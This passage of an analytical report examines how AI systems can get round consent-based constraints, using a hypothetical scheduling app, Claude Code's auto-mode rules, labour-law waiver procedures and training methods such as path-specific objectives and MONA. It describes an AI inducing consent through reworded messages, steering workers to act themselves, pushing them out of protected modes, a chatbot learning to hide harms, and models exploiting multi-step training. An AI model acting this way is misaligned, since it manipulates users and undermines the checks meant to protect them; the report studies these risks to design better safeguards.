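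The definition of a forbidden act can also make consent relevant again. According to Anthropic's documentation, the automated check in Claude Code's "auto mode" applies "soft" prohibitions, which are lifted if the user explicitly asks for that exact action, and "hard" ones, which apply whatever the user wants. For example, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorize it to overwrite the history of a shared project, but asking for that operation by name does. In this report's terms, the soft rules are consent-checked and the hard rules are consent-blind.

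The built-in hard rule forbids sending code or secrets outside the user's own environment, and the user can't override it by asking. But users help decide what counts as outside by listing the servers and domains they trust. Once a destination is on the list, sending ordinary code there may no longer count as a leak. After auto mode has blocked several actions, Claude Code can offer to draft the list itself, partly from addresses in its recent commands. The user accepts or discards the whole draft and can edit it afterward.

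The offer is useful, since repeated blocks usually mean that the check doesn't recognize a company's own servers. Some protections also remain. For instance, making a repository private does not make it an acceptable place for passwords. Still, the user is now agreeing to a change in the definition rather than to a particular act, and may examine that change less closely. If the scheduling app could ask workers to accept a new definition of "shift", it could regain much of what the constraint took away. Neither the scheduler nor anyone it can ask should be able to change that definition.

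A more broadly worded rule, against "work of any kind within 11 hours of the last work", would cover standby and the second depot. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners handle such permissions, makes a related recommendation to let users choose between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach, so that an assistant cannot keep proposing variations of what they refused.

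Someone still has to interpret the wording, and a system that benefits from a lenient interpretation has an incentive to influence whoever makes it. Bajgar and Horenovsky regard this as one of the main open problems in their proposal. They suggest a procedure based on chance. When a system proposes a plan, it also predicts the plan's consequences. A random draw then decides whether the plan goes ahead:

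- If it does, evaluators later check whether the predictions were accurate.
- If it doesn't, future adjudicators read the predictions and decide whether the plan would have violated anyone's rights. Since nobody carried out the plan, its effects cannot have swayed them.

In principle, the scheduler would then do worse if it described standby misleadingly, because inaccurate predictions would count against it whenever the plan went ahead. The procedure would burden a firm that needs a roster every night, since the firm would have to abandon some good plans at random. The scheduler also writes the descriptions, and even an accurate description can be persuasive.

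### Getting the person to do it herself

A scheduler that cannot assign a short night can still encourage the worker to arrange one. It could message her that a 6:00 shift is open and that her colleague Sam would swap. If she then makes the swap on the firm's noticeboard, she has a short night that the scheduler did not assign.

Williams and colleagues observed a similar pattern in an experiment in which simulated users asked a chatbot whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The simulation made users who went ahead enjoy it and rate the chatbot higher later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the negative consequences, and many more users went ahead, without the chatbot having to do anything harmful itself. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic because it assumed that everyone would enjoy the harmful act. The experiment still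 shows that training can produce this behaviour when the person's own action raises the score, as it does for the scheduler.

For the workers, this route can be worse than a consent-checked constraint, because a worker whom the app persuades can take the shift without any check on their consent. Suppose all 50 willing workers arrange their own short nights and gain $2,000 in total. If the app also persuades 20 unwilling workers to do so, their losses cancel that gain. If it persuades more than 72, the workers as a group lose more than the $5,200 they would have lost with the check.

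Fewer people will probably follow through when they have to make the arrangements themselves. A designer can reduce the number further by making the constraint cover promoting short nights as well as assigning them, so that the app may not mention a 6:00 shift to anyone who finishes after 19:00. This would not affect a worner who phones her manager unprompted. It is less clear whether posting every open shift on a public board counts as promotion. Everyone gets the same truthful information, but a scheduler that chose when to post and which shifts to leave open could still target particular people.

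### Moving the person out of the protected setting

A constraint usually applies only in certain places, to certain people or while a certain setting is on. The system may be able to move a person outside the constraint's scope, as the scheduling firm could by listing the worker as a contractor.

Claude Code's hard rules, which Anthropic calls "hard denies", show how this can happen with software. The rules apply only in auto mode, so a user who wants to send code to an outside server can switch to another mode or run the command without Claude. Leaving auto mode is not rare. Before it became the default, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission checks.

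This exit is reasonable for a coding assistant. The person at the keyboard often owns the code, and a rule she could never turn off would make the product useless for some legitimate work. Having to change modes also gives her a moment to reconsider, which saying yes in the middle of a task does not. A company can close the exit for its employees by setting some prohibitions centrally, so that individual users cannot override them. The party the rule protects, which may be the company, then controls whether it applies.

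The exit would matter much more in the scheduling app. Suppose the 11-hour constraint applied only in "standard mode", and workers could choose "flexible mode" in the settings. The scheduler would have no reason to ask workers to waive the constraint for a particular night, but it would have a stronger reason than before to get them to switch modes, because one yes would lift the constraint for every later night. If flexible mode saves the firm $150 on each of ten nights, the switch is worth $1,500 to the scheduler. A consent-blind constraint that workers can consent to turn off is therefore a consent-checked constraint in which each yes is worth more to the scheduler.

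A designer therefore has to examine the rule for when a constraint stops applying as carefully as the constraint itself. In Claude Code, the built-in rule about bypassing auto mode is soft, so an explicit instruction from the user can lift it. For workers, the end of the constraint should probably depend on facts the firm cannot change by asking, such as whether the person still works there.

### Rights that depend on consent

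These failures are all practical, and better engineering could reduce them. Consent-dependent rights, such as the right against unwanted surgery, set a conceptual limit, because a system violates them only if it acts without consent.

Simons's *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law* quotes the legal scholar Heidi Hurd on what consent does: "Consent turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". It also turns a theft into a gift. A system that ignored consent would have to treat both acts in each pair the same way. A banking assistant, for example, could not send $50 to the user's sister for her birthday, because it would treat the transfer as theft even though the user had permitted it.

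Ordinary data sharing would stop as well. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that shares the user's address with a restaurant while making a booking. If a constraint forbade disclosing her address regardless of consent, the assistant could not make the booking, order a taxi to her door or have a parcel delivered.

The formula for the scheduling example gives the same answer here. Suppose 1,000 patients agree to a knee operation. For 990 of them it is worth $10,000, and the hospital has talked the other ten into an operation that leaves them $30,000 worse off. If the same check accepts 90% of genuine consents and 20% of induced ones, patients gain about $8.85 million. Ignoring consent would block every operation and yield zero. The hospital would have to talk almost 1,500 patients, rather than ten, into harmful operations before banning all the operations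 did better.

American law does not provide a ready-made list of these rights. Geisinger, in *Does Saying “Yes” Always Make It Right?*, shows that the law hasn't settled how consent fits into battery, the civil wrong of harmful or offensive contact. On one view, lack of consent is part of the definition of battery, so a surgeon who operates on a willing patient has not committed it. On the other, the operation meets the definition, and the patient's consent is the surgeon's defence. Earlier editions of the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law, took the first view, but the third edition takes no position. The surgeon is not liable on either view, so settling the question would not change what a surgical AI system may do.

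A worker's right to rest protects her from fatigue as well as from unwelcome orders, and her consent only deals with the orders. If she happily gives up four hours of rest, she is as tired at 6:00 as if she had given them up reluctantly, and just as likely to drop a pallet on someone. One might object that every right a person can waive depends on consent in this sense. Dempsey, for example, argues that when consent is valid and the other person acts on it, the act no longer wrongs the person who consented. That would apply to a short night as much as to an operation, but preventing that wrong is only one purpose of the right to rest.

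### Which rights suit which design

The clearest sign that a right depends on consent is that nobody can say what it forbids without mentioning consent. A system can use a clock to check that a worker has 11 hours between shifts, but no instrument can measure whether a patient wanted an operation. If consent changes what the act is, the system has to check for consent, however imperfectly.

Designers can sometimes make part of a consent-dependent right non-waivable. An employer may need to know where a driver is during a delivery, and the driver may have good reasons to share her location. A ban on using her location to choose when to send her requests could apply whether or not she consents, much as the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work does. She could still share her location for other purposes.

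For rights that don't depend on consent in this way, the next step is to establish who benefits from the waiver. If the waiver raises the system's own score, the number of induced waivers, I, is likely to be large. If it benefits only the person who gives it, there is little reason to induce it. The answer can differ for the same act. A hospital might score one system on patients' recovery and another on the number of operation slots it fills, and consents obtained by the second system deserve more suspicion even for identical surgery. Someone other than the system's owner may also benefit, as when a company pays an assistant's developer for each user who shares her contacts.

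The harm, h, is smaller if the person can undo the waiver. If a worker can cancel a month of short nights after the first, she loses one night's rest to a bad waiver instead of perhaps twenty. Information is much harder to take back. In the restaurant example, the first restaurant may have no table, but it already has her address. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* adds that other companies may have stored the data, and that a second AI agent may keep acting as though her consent were still in effect.

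Finally, many waivers together may harm other people, as in Basu's argument. Let e be what each accepted waiver costs everyone else. Checking consent then yields

αG(g − e) − βI(h + e)

If e is greater than g, the total is negative even with a perfect check that rejects every induced waiver. With g at $40, this happens when one worker's short night costs her 999 colleagues a little more than four cents each. Better consent checks can't fix this, because genuine waivers cause the harm too. Sometimes a single waiver is enough to affect others. When a user in Yan's study let the assistant read her private messages, she also exposed what her friends had written, and nobody would have asked for their consent.

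Here is how these tests apply to some of the cases:

| Act | Does consent change what it is? | Does the system profit? | Can the person undo it? | Do many waivers harm others? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee operation | Yes | Only if its score rewards operations | No | No |
| $50 gift to a sister | Yes | Rarely | Only if she returns it | No |
| Publishing one's medical history | Yes | Rarely | No | Sometimes, by revealing relatives' risks |
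| One seven-hour night | No | Yes | No, but the tiredness passes | Yes, if firms come to expect it |
| Using a worker's past answers to time requests | No | Yes | Not once the system has learned from them | Yes |

Ignoring consent is easiest to justify in the bottom row, and checking it is easiest to justify for the gift. Publishing a medical history is harder to decide. The patient can't undo it, which is a reason for caution, but her assistant gains nothing from publication, so if she consents by mistake, the mistake is more likely to be her own than one the assistant induced.

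The single short night is less clear-cut than the scheduling example suggests. One night does modest harm, and a worker who wants the money has a real complaint if she is refused. Ignoring her consent is still better because the scheduler profits from her agreement and can ask 1,000 people for theirs. If the firm stopped scoring the system on staffing cost and let workers propose short nights without being asked, the number of induced waivers might fall below 90, and respecting consent that passes the same check would then be better than ignoring it.

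## Designs between ignoring consent and checking it on the spot

A consent-blind scheduler turns away the worker who is saving for a flat, while a consent-checked one may accept consent that it talked the worker into a minute earlier. Legislators and judges have faced the same difficulty with employers. They have often let people waive a right, but only after a delay, with advice, with an official's approval, or once the person knows what she is giving up. Hudson's case for letting people prove their consent assumed that such procedures work. The actual rules show where they might fail against a persuasive AI system.

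### Who holds the right at the start

In *Human Behavior and the Law of Work* (2001), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares three ways of dividing rights between employers and workers. The employer can hold a right unless the worker bargains for it, the worker can hold it unless she waives it, or the worker can hold it and be unable to waive it. Sunstein finds waivable rights promising in many areas because an employer who wants a waiver has to ask for it, and the worker learns from the request that she has the right. He thinks non-waivable rights are too rigid for many purposes. But he also thinks ordinary contract rules may make waiving too easy, so he suggests cooling-off periods and minimum protections that workers cannot waive.

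In standard economic theory, if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will trade a right until whoever values it most has it, no matter who held it at the start. Sunstein tested this in *Switching the Default Rule* by asking about 150 law students to imagine taking a $120,000 job at a law firm. Half of them said how much salary they would give up for two extra weeks of holiday, and their median answer was $6,000. The others imagined already having a waivable right to those weeks and said how much the firm would have to pay them to give it up. Their median answer was $13,000.

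No real job or money was at stake, and Sunstein leaves open whether people who hold a right value it more or just bargain harder. Still, the result suggests that a scheduler would have to pay a worker more to give up rest if she regarded it as hers from the start. Regarding it as hers offers less protection against an app that gets her agreement by rewording a message, since she never names a price.

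The effect also depends on people knowing the rule, and *How Wrong Are Employees About Their Rights, and Why Does It Matter?* (Estlund 2002) gives reasons to doubt that they do. Most American employers can dismiss a worker without giving a reason. Yet in Pauline Kim's surveys in Missouri, California and New York, about 90% of workers thought it illegal to fire someone out of personal dislike, and over 80% thought the same of replacing someone with a person who would do the job for less.

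Kim then showed them a personnel manual in which the company reserved the right to dismiss anyone "at any time, for any reason". In each state, between 63% and 70% still thought replacing a worker with a cheaper one was illegal. Kim's explanation is that people assume the law forbids whatever is unfair. Estlund adds that workers may read such a clause as bluster because, taken literally, it would allow discrimination, which is plainly illegal.

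Estlund concludes that giving workers the right by default would change little if employers could remove it with a standard sentence in a handbook. A waiver should count only if the procedure ensures that workers understand what they are losing. She admits that a worker who understands this fully may still have no real choice.

Employers make mistakes too. One study that Estlund cites put the direct cost of wrongful-dismissal law at about $100 per dismissal, but found that employers limited hiring as if the cost were a hundred times higher. A later analysis suggests that the hundredfold figure was an overestimate. Estreicher (2002) asks why the law should correct workers' errors and not employers'. Estlund's best answer is that employers profit from workers' mistakes. The scheduling firm would profit in the same way if workers wrongly believed that they would lose their jobs for refusing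 a short night.

To meet Estlund's standard, the app could ask a worker what will happen if she refuses, and leave c_i at 0 if she gets it wrong. But the system could learn to tell her the right answer just before asking. She might then type "nothing will happen" while still expecting to lose her Saturday shift. Someone outside the system would have to ask the question and check that the answer was true.

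### Time to think and someone to ask

In 1990, the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act set detailed conditions for waiving a claim of age discrimination. Employers often offer departing workers money in return for a promise not to sue. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor § 626* (2023), such a waiver is valid only if the worker gives it knowingly and voluntarily. At a minimum, the agreement must be in language she can understand, name the age discrimination law, and give her something she was not already owed. The employer must also give her:

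- written advice to consult a lawyer
- at least 21 days to consider the offer, or 45 if it is part of a group programme
- at least seven days after signing to change her mind

In a group layoff, the employer must tell everyone the job titles and ages of the people it selected, and the ages of those in the same jobs whom it did not select. A worker can use this list to see whether the firm mostly picked older people. If the waiver is disputed in court, the employer must prove that it met the conditions. These time limits were still in the U.S. Code in January 2026.

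The employer must offer 21 days, but the worker can sign on the first day. The EEOC's *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements*, a guide from the agency that enforces the law, explains that neither side can shorten or waive the seven days for any reason. A worker who waives her discrimination claim therefore still has a week to reconsider.

A worker at a bus stop at 23:10 can't take three weeks to decide whether to start at 6:00. The firm could instead invite workers in November to register for short nights in December, with 21 days to decide and seven to withdraw. The worker saving for a flat would probably be happy with that.

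But the scheduler could spend those seven days thanking her, awarding her a badge and showing her the bonuses she is about to earn. Silence counts as confirmation under the American rule, so the system only has to keep her from acting. A better version would stop all messages about the offer during the wait and require her to say yes again at the end. In the numerical comparison, the check accepted 20% of induced waivers and had to accept fewer than 5.1% to do better than ignoring consent. If the wait led three quarters of the workers who gave those accepted waivers to drop out, the rate would fall to 5%, which is just low enough. If messages during the wait meant that only two thirds dropped out, the rate would be 6.7%, which is too high. Both figures assume that no willing worker drops out.

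A waiting period helps even less when someone understands the offer but needs the money. In one case in the EEOC's guide, a dismissed worker waived her claims in exchange for ten weeks' pay. She was her grandchildren's guardian and her family's source of income, and she later argued that she had no real choice. Another three weeks to decide would not have eased her financial problems, which the court held did not amount to duress.

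Advice has a similar limit, because an adviser can explain a waiver to a worker but can't offer her another job. The American employer has to recommend a lawyer but doesn't have to pay for one. According to Davidov, a British scheme from 2013 does require the company to pay for advice. It lets employees give up several rights, including protection from unfair dismissal, in exchange for at least £2,000 of shares in the company. The agreement is valid only if an independent adviser has explained it at least seven days beforehand. Davidov objects that advice can create an illusion of free choice when the employer has coerced the worker.

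California combined advice with a requirement to be specific in AB 2602, a law on contracts that let a company use a digital replica of a performer's voice or likeness. Under the text that FindLaw (2025) reproduces, a term fails only if it meets three conditions together. The replica would replace work the performer would otherwise have done in person, the contract does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer in the way the law requires. For replicas that replace such work, the results are:

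| Description of the uses | Qualifying lawyer or union | Does the law block the term? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specific | Yes | No |
| Specific | No | No |
| Vague | Yes | No |
| Vague | No | Yes, unless the uses fit the contract and the character of the original work |

An actor without a lawyer can sign away the use of a replica if the contract is specific enough. A language model can write a precise list of 400 uses in seconds, and the actor is unlikely to read it all, so requiring specificity may protect her less than it did when somebody had to think of each use and write it down. A law that required both a specific description and representation would close this gap, but it could also stop an actor with no union and little money from taking a job she wants.

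The representation rule is stricter than the American rule on age claims. Either a lawyer must have negotiated the replica rights for the performer, with the commercial terms stated clearly in a document she signed or initialled, or her union's collective agreement must expressly cover digital replicas. The equivalent for an AI scheduler would be an adviser who acts for the worker and whom the system cannot choose. If the system could recommend advisers, it would soon identify those whose clients usually consented and could steer workers to them.

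### Approval by someone outside

For decades, American wage law has relied on outsiders to approve settlements. The leading case is *Lynn's Food Stores, Inc. v. United States* (1982), decided by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. According to Quimbee's summary of the case for law students, the Labor Department found that a grocery company owed its employees about $10,000 in back wages. After failing to settle with the department, the company offered the employees $1,000 to share, about a tenth of what it owed, if each of them waived any claim under the Fair Labor Standards Act. It then asked a court to approve the deal.

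The Eleventh Circuit held that employees could settle such claims in only two ways, a rule it repeated in *Nall v Mal Motels Inc*. Either the Labor Department supervises the settlement, or the employees sue and a judge reviews the terms. *Kuczmaski et al v. US FoodService*, a 2007 case from the Middle District of Alabama, quotes the reason for treating lawsuits differently. A suit brought by employees provides "some assurance of an adversarial context", and the employees are likely to have a lawyer.

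Courts and lawyers now disagree about whether courts need to approve every settlement. *Has Lynn's Food Grown Stale?*, a report by Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers, finds that most federal courts followed the rule for 40 years but that more are now questioning it. Hank and Storch, who are also employers' lawyers, point out that nothing in the Act's text requires a judge to approve a settlement between one worker and her employer. Approval also takes time, and a worker may prefer $3,000 this month to the $4,000 a judge might get her next spring.

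An AI scheduler under this design could send each waiver to a reviewer but would have to wait for a decision before assigning the shift. Reviewing 400 requests a month at 20 minutes each would take 133 hours, or most of a full-time job. The firm would be tempted to cut the time per request. The reviewer might also become less attentive, like the testers who stopped fewer dangerous commands after 50 permission prompts.

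A more basic weakness is that the reviewer depends on what other people tell her. By the time a settlement reaches a judge, the employer and the worker both want it approved, so nobody in court argues against it. The scheduler would probably write the summary of each request, and it could learn which summaries get approved. It would then be trying to persuade one reviewer instead of 1,000 workers. The reasoning in *Lynn's Food* suggests letting the worker or her representative start the process. A reviewer who speaks to the worker outside the app, and can see how many messages it sent her, would learn more than one who reads a well-written file.

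### Asking after the facts are known

A waiver is harder to judge when it covers something that hasn't happened yet. A new employee who agrees to take all disputes to private arbitration may imagine a disagreement over expenses, if she imagines any dispute at all, but she is unlikely to imagine that her manager will assault her.

Since March 2022, the U.S. Code's *No validity or enforceability* has let someone who alleges sexual harassment or assault set aside an arbitration agreement, or an agreement not to join a group lawsuit, that she made before the dispute arose. She can still choose arbitration, perhaps because it is private, but the employer cannot make that choice for her.

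The rule for age discrimination claims is similar but stricter, since a waiver can't cover discrimination that happens after the worker signs. She can settle a claim over a past dismissal, but not one over a bad reference the employer may give her next year.

In the scheduling app, this design would prevent an agreement made in November from binding a worker in December. She could decide again on the night without penalty, knowing how tired she is and whether her child is ill. This conflicts with a waiting period, which requires the app to ask early. The two can be combined if the worker registers in advance and the app asks her to confirm before each shift. She needs both time to think calmly about short nights in general and current information about the particular night.

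However, the second request gives a persuasive system another chance to influence her. It could send the request while she is still at the depot with her colleagues, or word it so that refusing sounds like breaking a promise. Even a neutral procedure can settle the choice without her noticing. The American Arbitration Association's *Sexual Harassment Disputes or Sexual Assault Disputes* (2022) presumes that anyone who files a demand for arbitration over harassment has chosen to arbitrate. That is reasonable for someone with a lawyer. But an employer's AI assistant could give a distressed employee the arbitration form first, and she would make the choice by completing it.

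According to FindLaw, the 2022 law also requires a court, not the arbitrator, to decide whether the law applies to an agreement, whatever the contract says. This prevents one way of manipulating the law's scope. Similarly, if an AI system's constraint depends on whether an earlier waiver covers tonight's shift, the system should not decide that itself.

### Keeping the power to withdraw

Medical research relies on a waiver that a person can end at any time. American federal rules require researchers to tell participants that they can stop without penalty or loss of benefits they are otherwise entitled to. A participant who has agreed to ten blood samples can leave after the second. In the usual view, she cannot give up her right to leave, even if she wants to promise to stay.

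The philosopher Eric Chwang disputes this in *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research* (2008). He starts from a presumption that people may give up their rights, because letting them do so coerces nobody and the paternalistic reasons for stopping them are weak. He then considers whether research is special because participants might be exploited, researchers have intimate access to their bodies, and some of what researchers do is irreversible. He thinks none of these is enough to make the right to withdraw inalienable. He also rejects comparisons with slavery contracts, because a research participant would not give up all future freedom as a slave would.

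The practical case for Chwang's view is that drop-outs can ruin a study. Suppose a trial needs 80 people to finish, and a fifth usually leave. The researchers must recruit 100 people and expose the 20 who leave to the drug for little benefit. If participants could bind themselves, the researchers could recruit 80 and pay each one more, which both sides might prefer.

The main difficulty is that participants learn what the trial is like while they are in it. Someone who promised to accept "moderate nausea" may find on the third day that she can't bear it. Chwang's argument is more convincing for a short study with familiar procedures than for one with unknown side effects. It is also less convincing when the person who wants the promise can easily get it. A scheduler might get a promise from a worker in five minutes and then hold her to it for a year.

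Letting a worker withdraw a waiver limits the damage from a bad one, as it does with consent to data use, and the firm can still ask for enough notice to find a replacement. An AI system would have to let her set c_i to 0 at any time, at least as easily as she set it to 1.

A persuasive system would concentrate on the moment when the worker tries to cancel. It could answer each attempt with a friendly question, offer a smaller commitment, or remind her that a colleague is relying on her. It could also give worse shifts to people who cancel. The firm could prevent the last tactic by having a separate program assign Saturdays without access to the consent records. But this design does not help a worker who has stopped thinking about the agreement and never tries to leave it.

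### Davidov's combination

Davidov would combine several of these conditions. He presumes that the employer imposed any waiver of a labour right, and would make the employer prove otherwise with evidence beyond a contract its own lawyers drafted. The law could also require expert advice, or approval by a union or government agency. Some minimum would stay non-waivable in every case.

He suggests a weekly limit of perhaps 45 working hours that a worker could waive under certain conditions, and an absolute limit of 50. The waiver would expire after a set time, and the worker would get extra rest later in return. In the roster example, the normal rest between shifts might stay at 11 hours, with an absolute minimum of nine. The worker who finished at 23:00 could then agree to start at 8:00 but not at 6:00.

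A minimum reduces both the harm from each bad waiver and the gain to willing workers. In the numerical comparison, 45 genuine waivers worth $40 each and 70 induced ones that cost $100 each passed the check. If giving up two hours instead of four halved the gain from each genuine waiver to $20, the harm from each induced one would have to fall below $13 for checking to beat ignoring consent. That is possible if the last hours of lost sleep cause most of the harm, but a minimum alone is unlikely to be enough.

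Requiring compensation for waiving a right is probably the most useful condition against an AI system. Davidov would require the employer to pay something that could plausibly be worth as much to the worker as the right. He observes that nobody freely swaps a right to £1,000 for £900. For working hours, he proposes a minimum payment set by law in proportion to the worker's hourly wage. Sunstein cites American overtime pay as an existing rule of this kind.

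Suppose the law required the firm to pay a worker $100 for each short night. The value of a waiver to the scheduler would fall from $150 to $50, so each extra percentage point of agreement would be worth 50 cents instead of $1.50. A worker who lost $100 by agreeing would break even. Rewording the message could still raise the number of waivers, but the firm would have to pay for each one.

Because the firm might recover the money by lowering basic wages, Davidov suggests requiring a union's approval as well. He thinks this would also give employers a reason to recognize unions, which have lost members for decades. A union is harder to wear down than one tired worker, but it may approve short nights that some of its members hate. A firm could also use its AI system to prepare arguments to persuade the union's negotiators, though they would at least have time to check them.

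Davidov accepts that conditions like these make waivers slower and more expensive. His proposal suits arrangements that last for weeks or months. When somebody has to fill a single shift by 6:00, there would not be enough time for most of the procedure.

### Removing the reward for a yes

The legal designs all leave the system with a reason to seek consent, and then try to filter the consent it obtains. A technical alternative lets consent count but gives the system no credit for influencing it.

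The starting point is *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), by Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, which calls a part of the world "delicate" if a system should not use it as a means to an end. A user's opinions are one example, and a worker's willingness to give up her rest could be another. The paper proposes training the system only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part. The scheduler's requests still affect consent, and consent still affects which rosters it may use, but its score leaves out whatever it gained by changing how many people agreed.

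One way to do this is to score every request as if workers had responded to a fixed, neutral message. Suppose 20% of workers accept such a message, and each waiver is worth $150. The three solicitations from the earlier example would then score as follows:

| Solicitation | Real acceptance rate | Ordinary score | Score at the neutral rate of 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain notification | 20% | $29 | $29 |
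| Plain notification with a $40 bonus | 50% | $54 | $21 |
| Reworded notification | 40% | $59 | $29 |

The reworded message no longer has any advantage, so the system has no reason to look for better wording. If a worker accepts the plain message, the firm can still give her the shift. Unlike a consent-blind constraint, this design lets the worker saving for a flat take the shift she wants.

The method also removes the incentive to offer a bonus, which now only adds to the cost. It doesn't distinguish between fair and unfair ways of getting consent, so the firm would have to set any bonus itself.

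The neutral rate is hard to estimate. If the firm uses the records of an app that has pressured workers for a year, the estimate will reflect that pressure. The firm could instead send a fixed message to a random group of workers who have never used the app, but someone has to write that message, and the firm would prefer wording that gets more acceptances.

A system with no incentive to influence people can still influence them by accident. If the plain and reworded messages both score $29 and the scheduler picks between them at random, about half the workers will get the more persuasive one. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their approach suits things that are safe as long as nobody is deliberately trying to change them. A worker's willingness to take one short night may fit that description, but a lonely user's attachment to an AI companion may not.

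The incentive can also return from outside the training process. If the firm keeps replacing its most expensive schedulers with copies of the cheapest, as in the example of the ten depots, it will still favour those that get the most waivers.

The 2022 paper did not test the method on language models, but *MONA* (2025), by Farquhar and other researchers at Google DeepMind, tested a related idea on them. Ordinary training rewards an early step if it leads to a good result later, so a model can learn to set up a trick in one step and use it to get reward in the next. MONA instead rewards each step for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be, regardless of what happens afterward.

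In two of the three test settings, language models did two-step tasks, such as writing tests for a program and then writing the program. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to exploit the set-up across the two steps, and MONA prevented this. The third setting was a simple grid world. If MONA were used to train a scheduler, the overseer would rate each request before anyone knew whether the worker had agreed, so the system would get no reward for the worker's agreement.

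MONA is not a path-specific objective, and none of its tests involved people's consent. It would fail if the overseer began approving messages because they worked, for example after reading weekly figures on staffing costs. To avoid this, the overseer would have to judge each message by whether it was fair to the worker, and the firm may have little reason to reward that.

### What developers let users waive

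AI companies already publish rules that let users lift some protections but not others. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, a business that builds products on Claude can restrict what Claude does for users, but cannot have it manipulate them or help with illegal acts against them. Users can ask for crude language or harsh feedback, and can tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal troubles, unless there are signs of risk.

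That last rule is a conditional waiver, and the model judges whether the condition holds. The constitution also absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. The user cannot waive these prohibitions, but they mainly protect other people, so the user's consent would not be a good reason to lift them.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its rules by who can override them. Neither users nor developers can override the highest-ranking rules. Others are defaults that a user can override, for instance by asking for a one-sided essay instead of a balanced answer.

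Under both documents, a user normally changes a default just by asking in the conversation, without a waiting period or outside advice. That is enough for a request to swear or argue one side, because the user can reverse it in the next message and the model has little to gain from it. It may not be enough when a user has talked to an AI companion every night for three months and then tells it to stop mentioning professional help.
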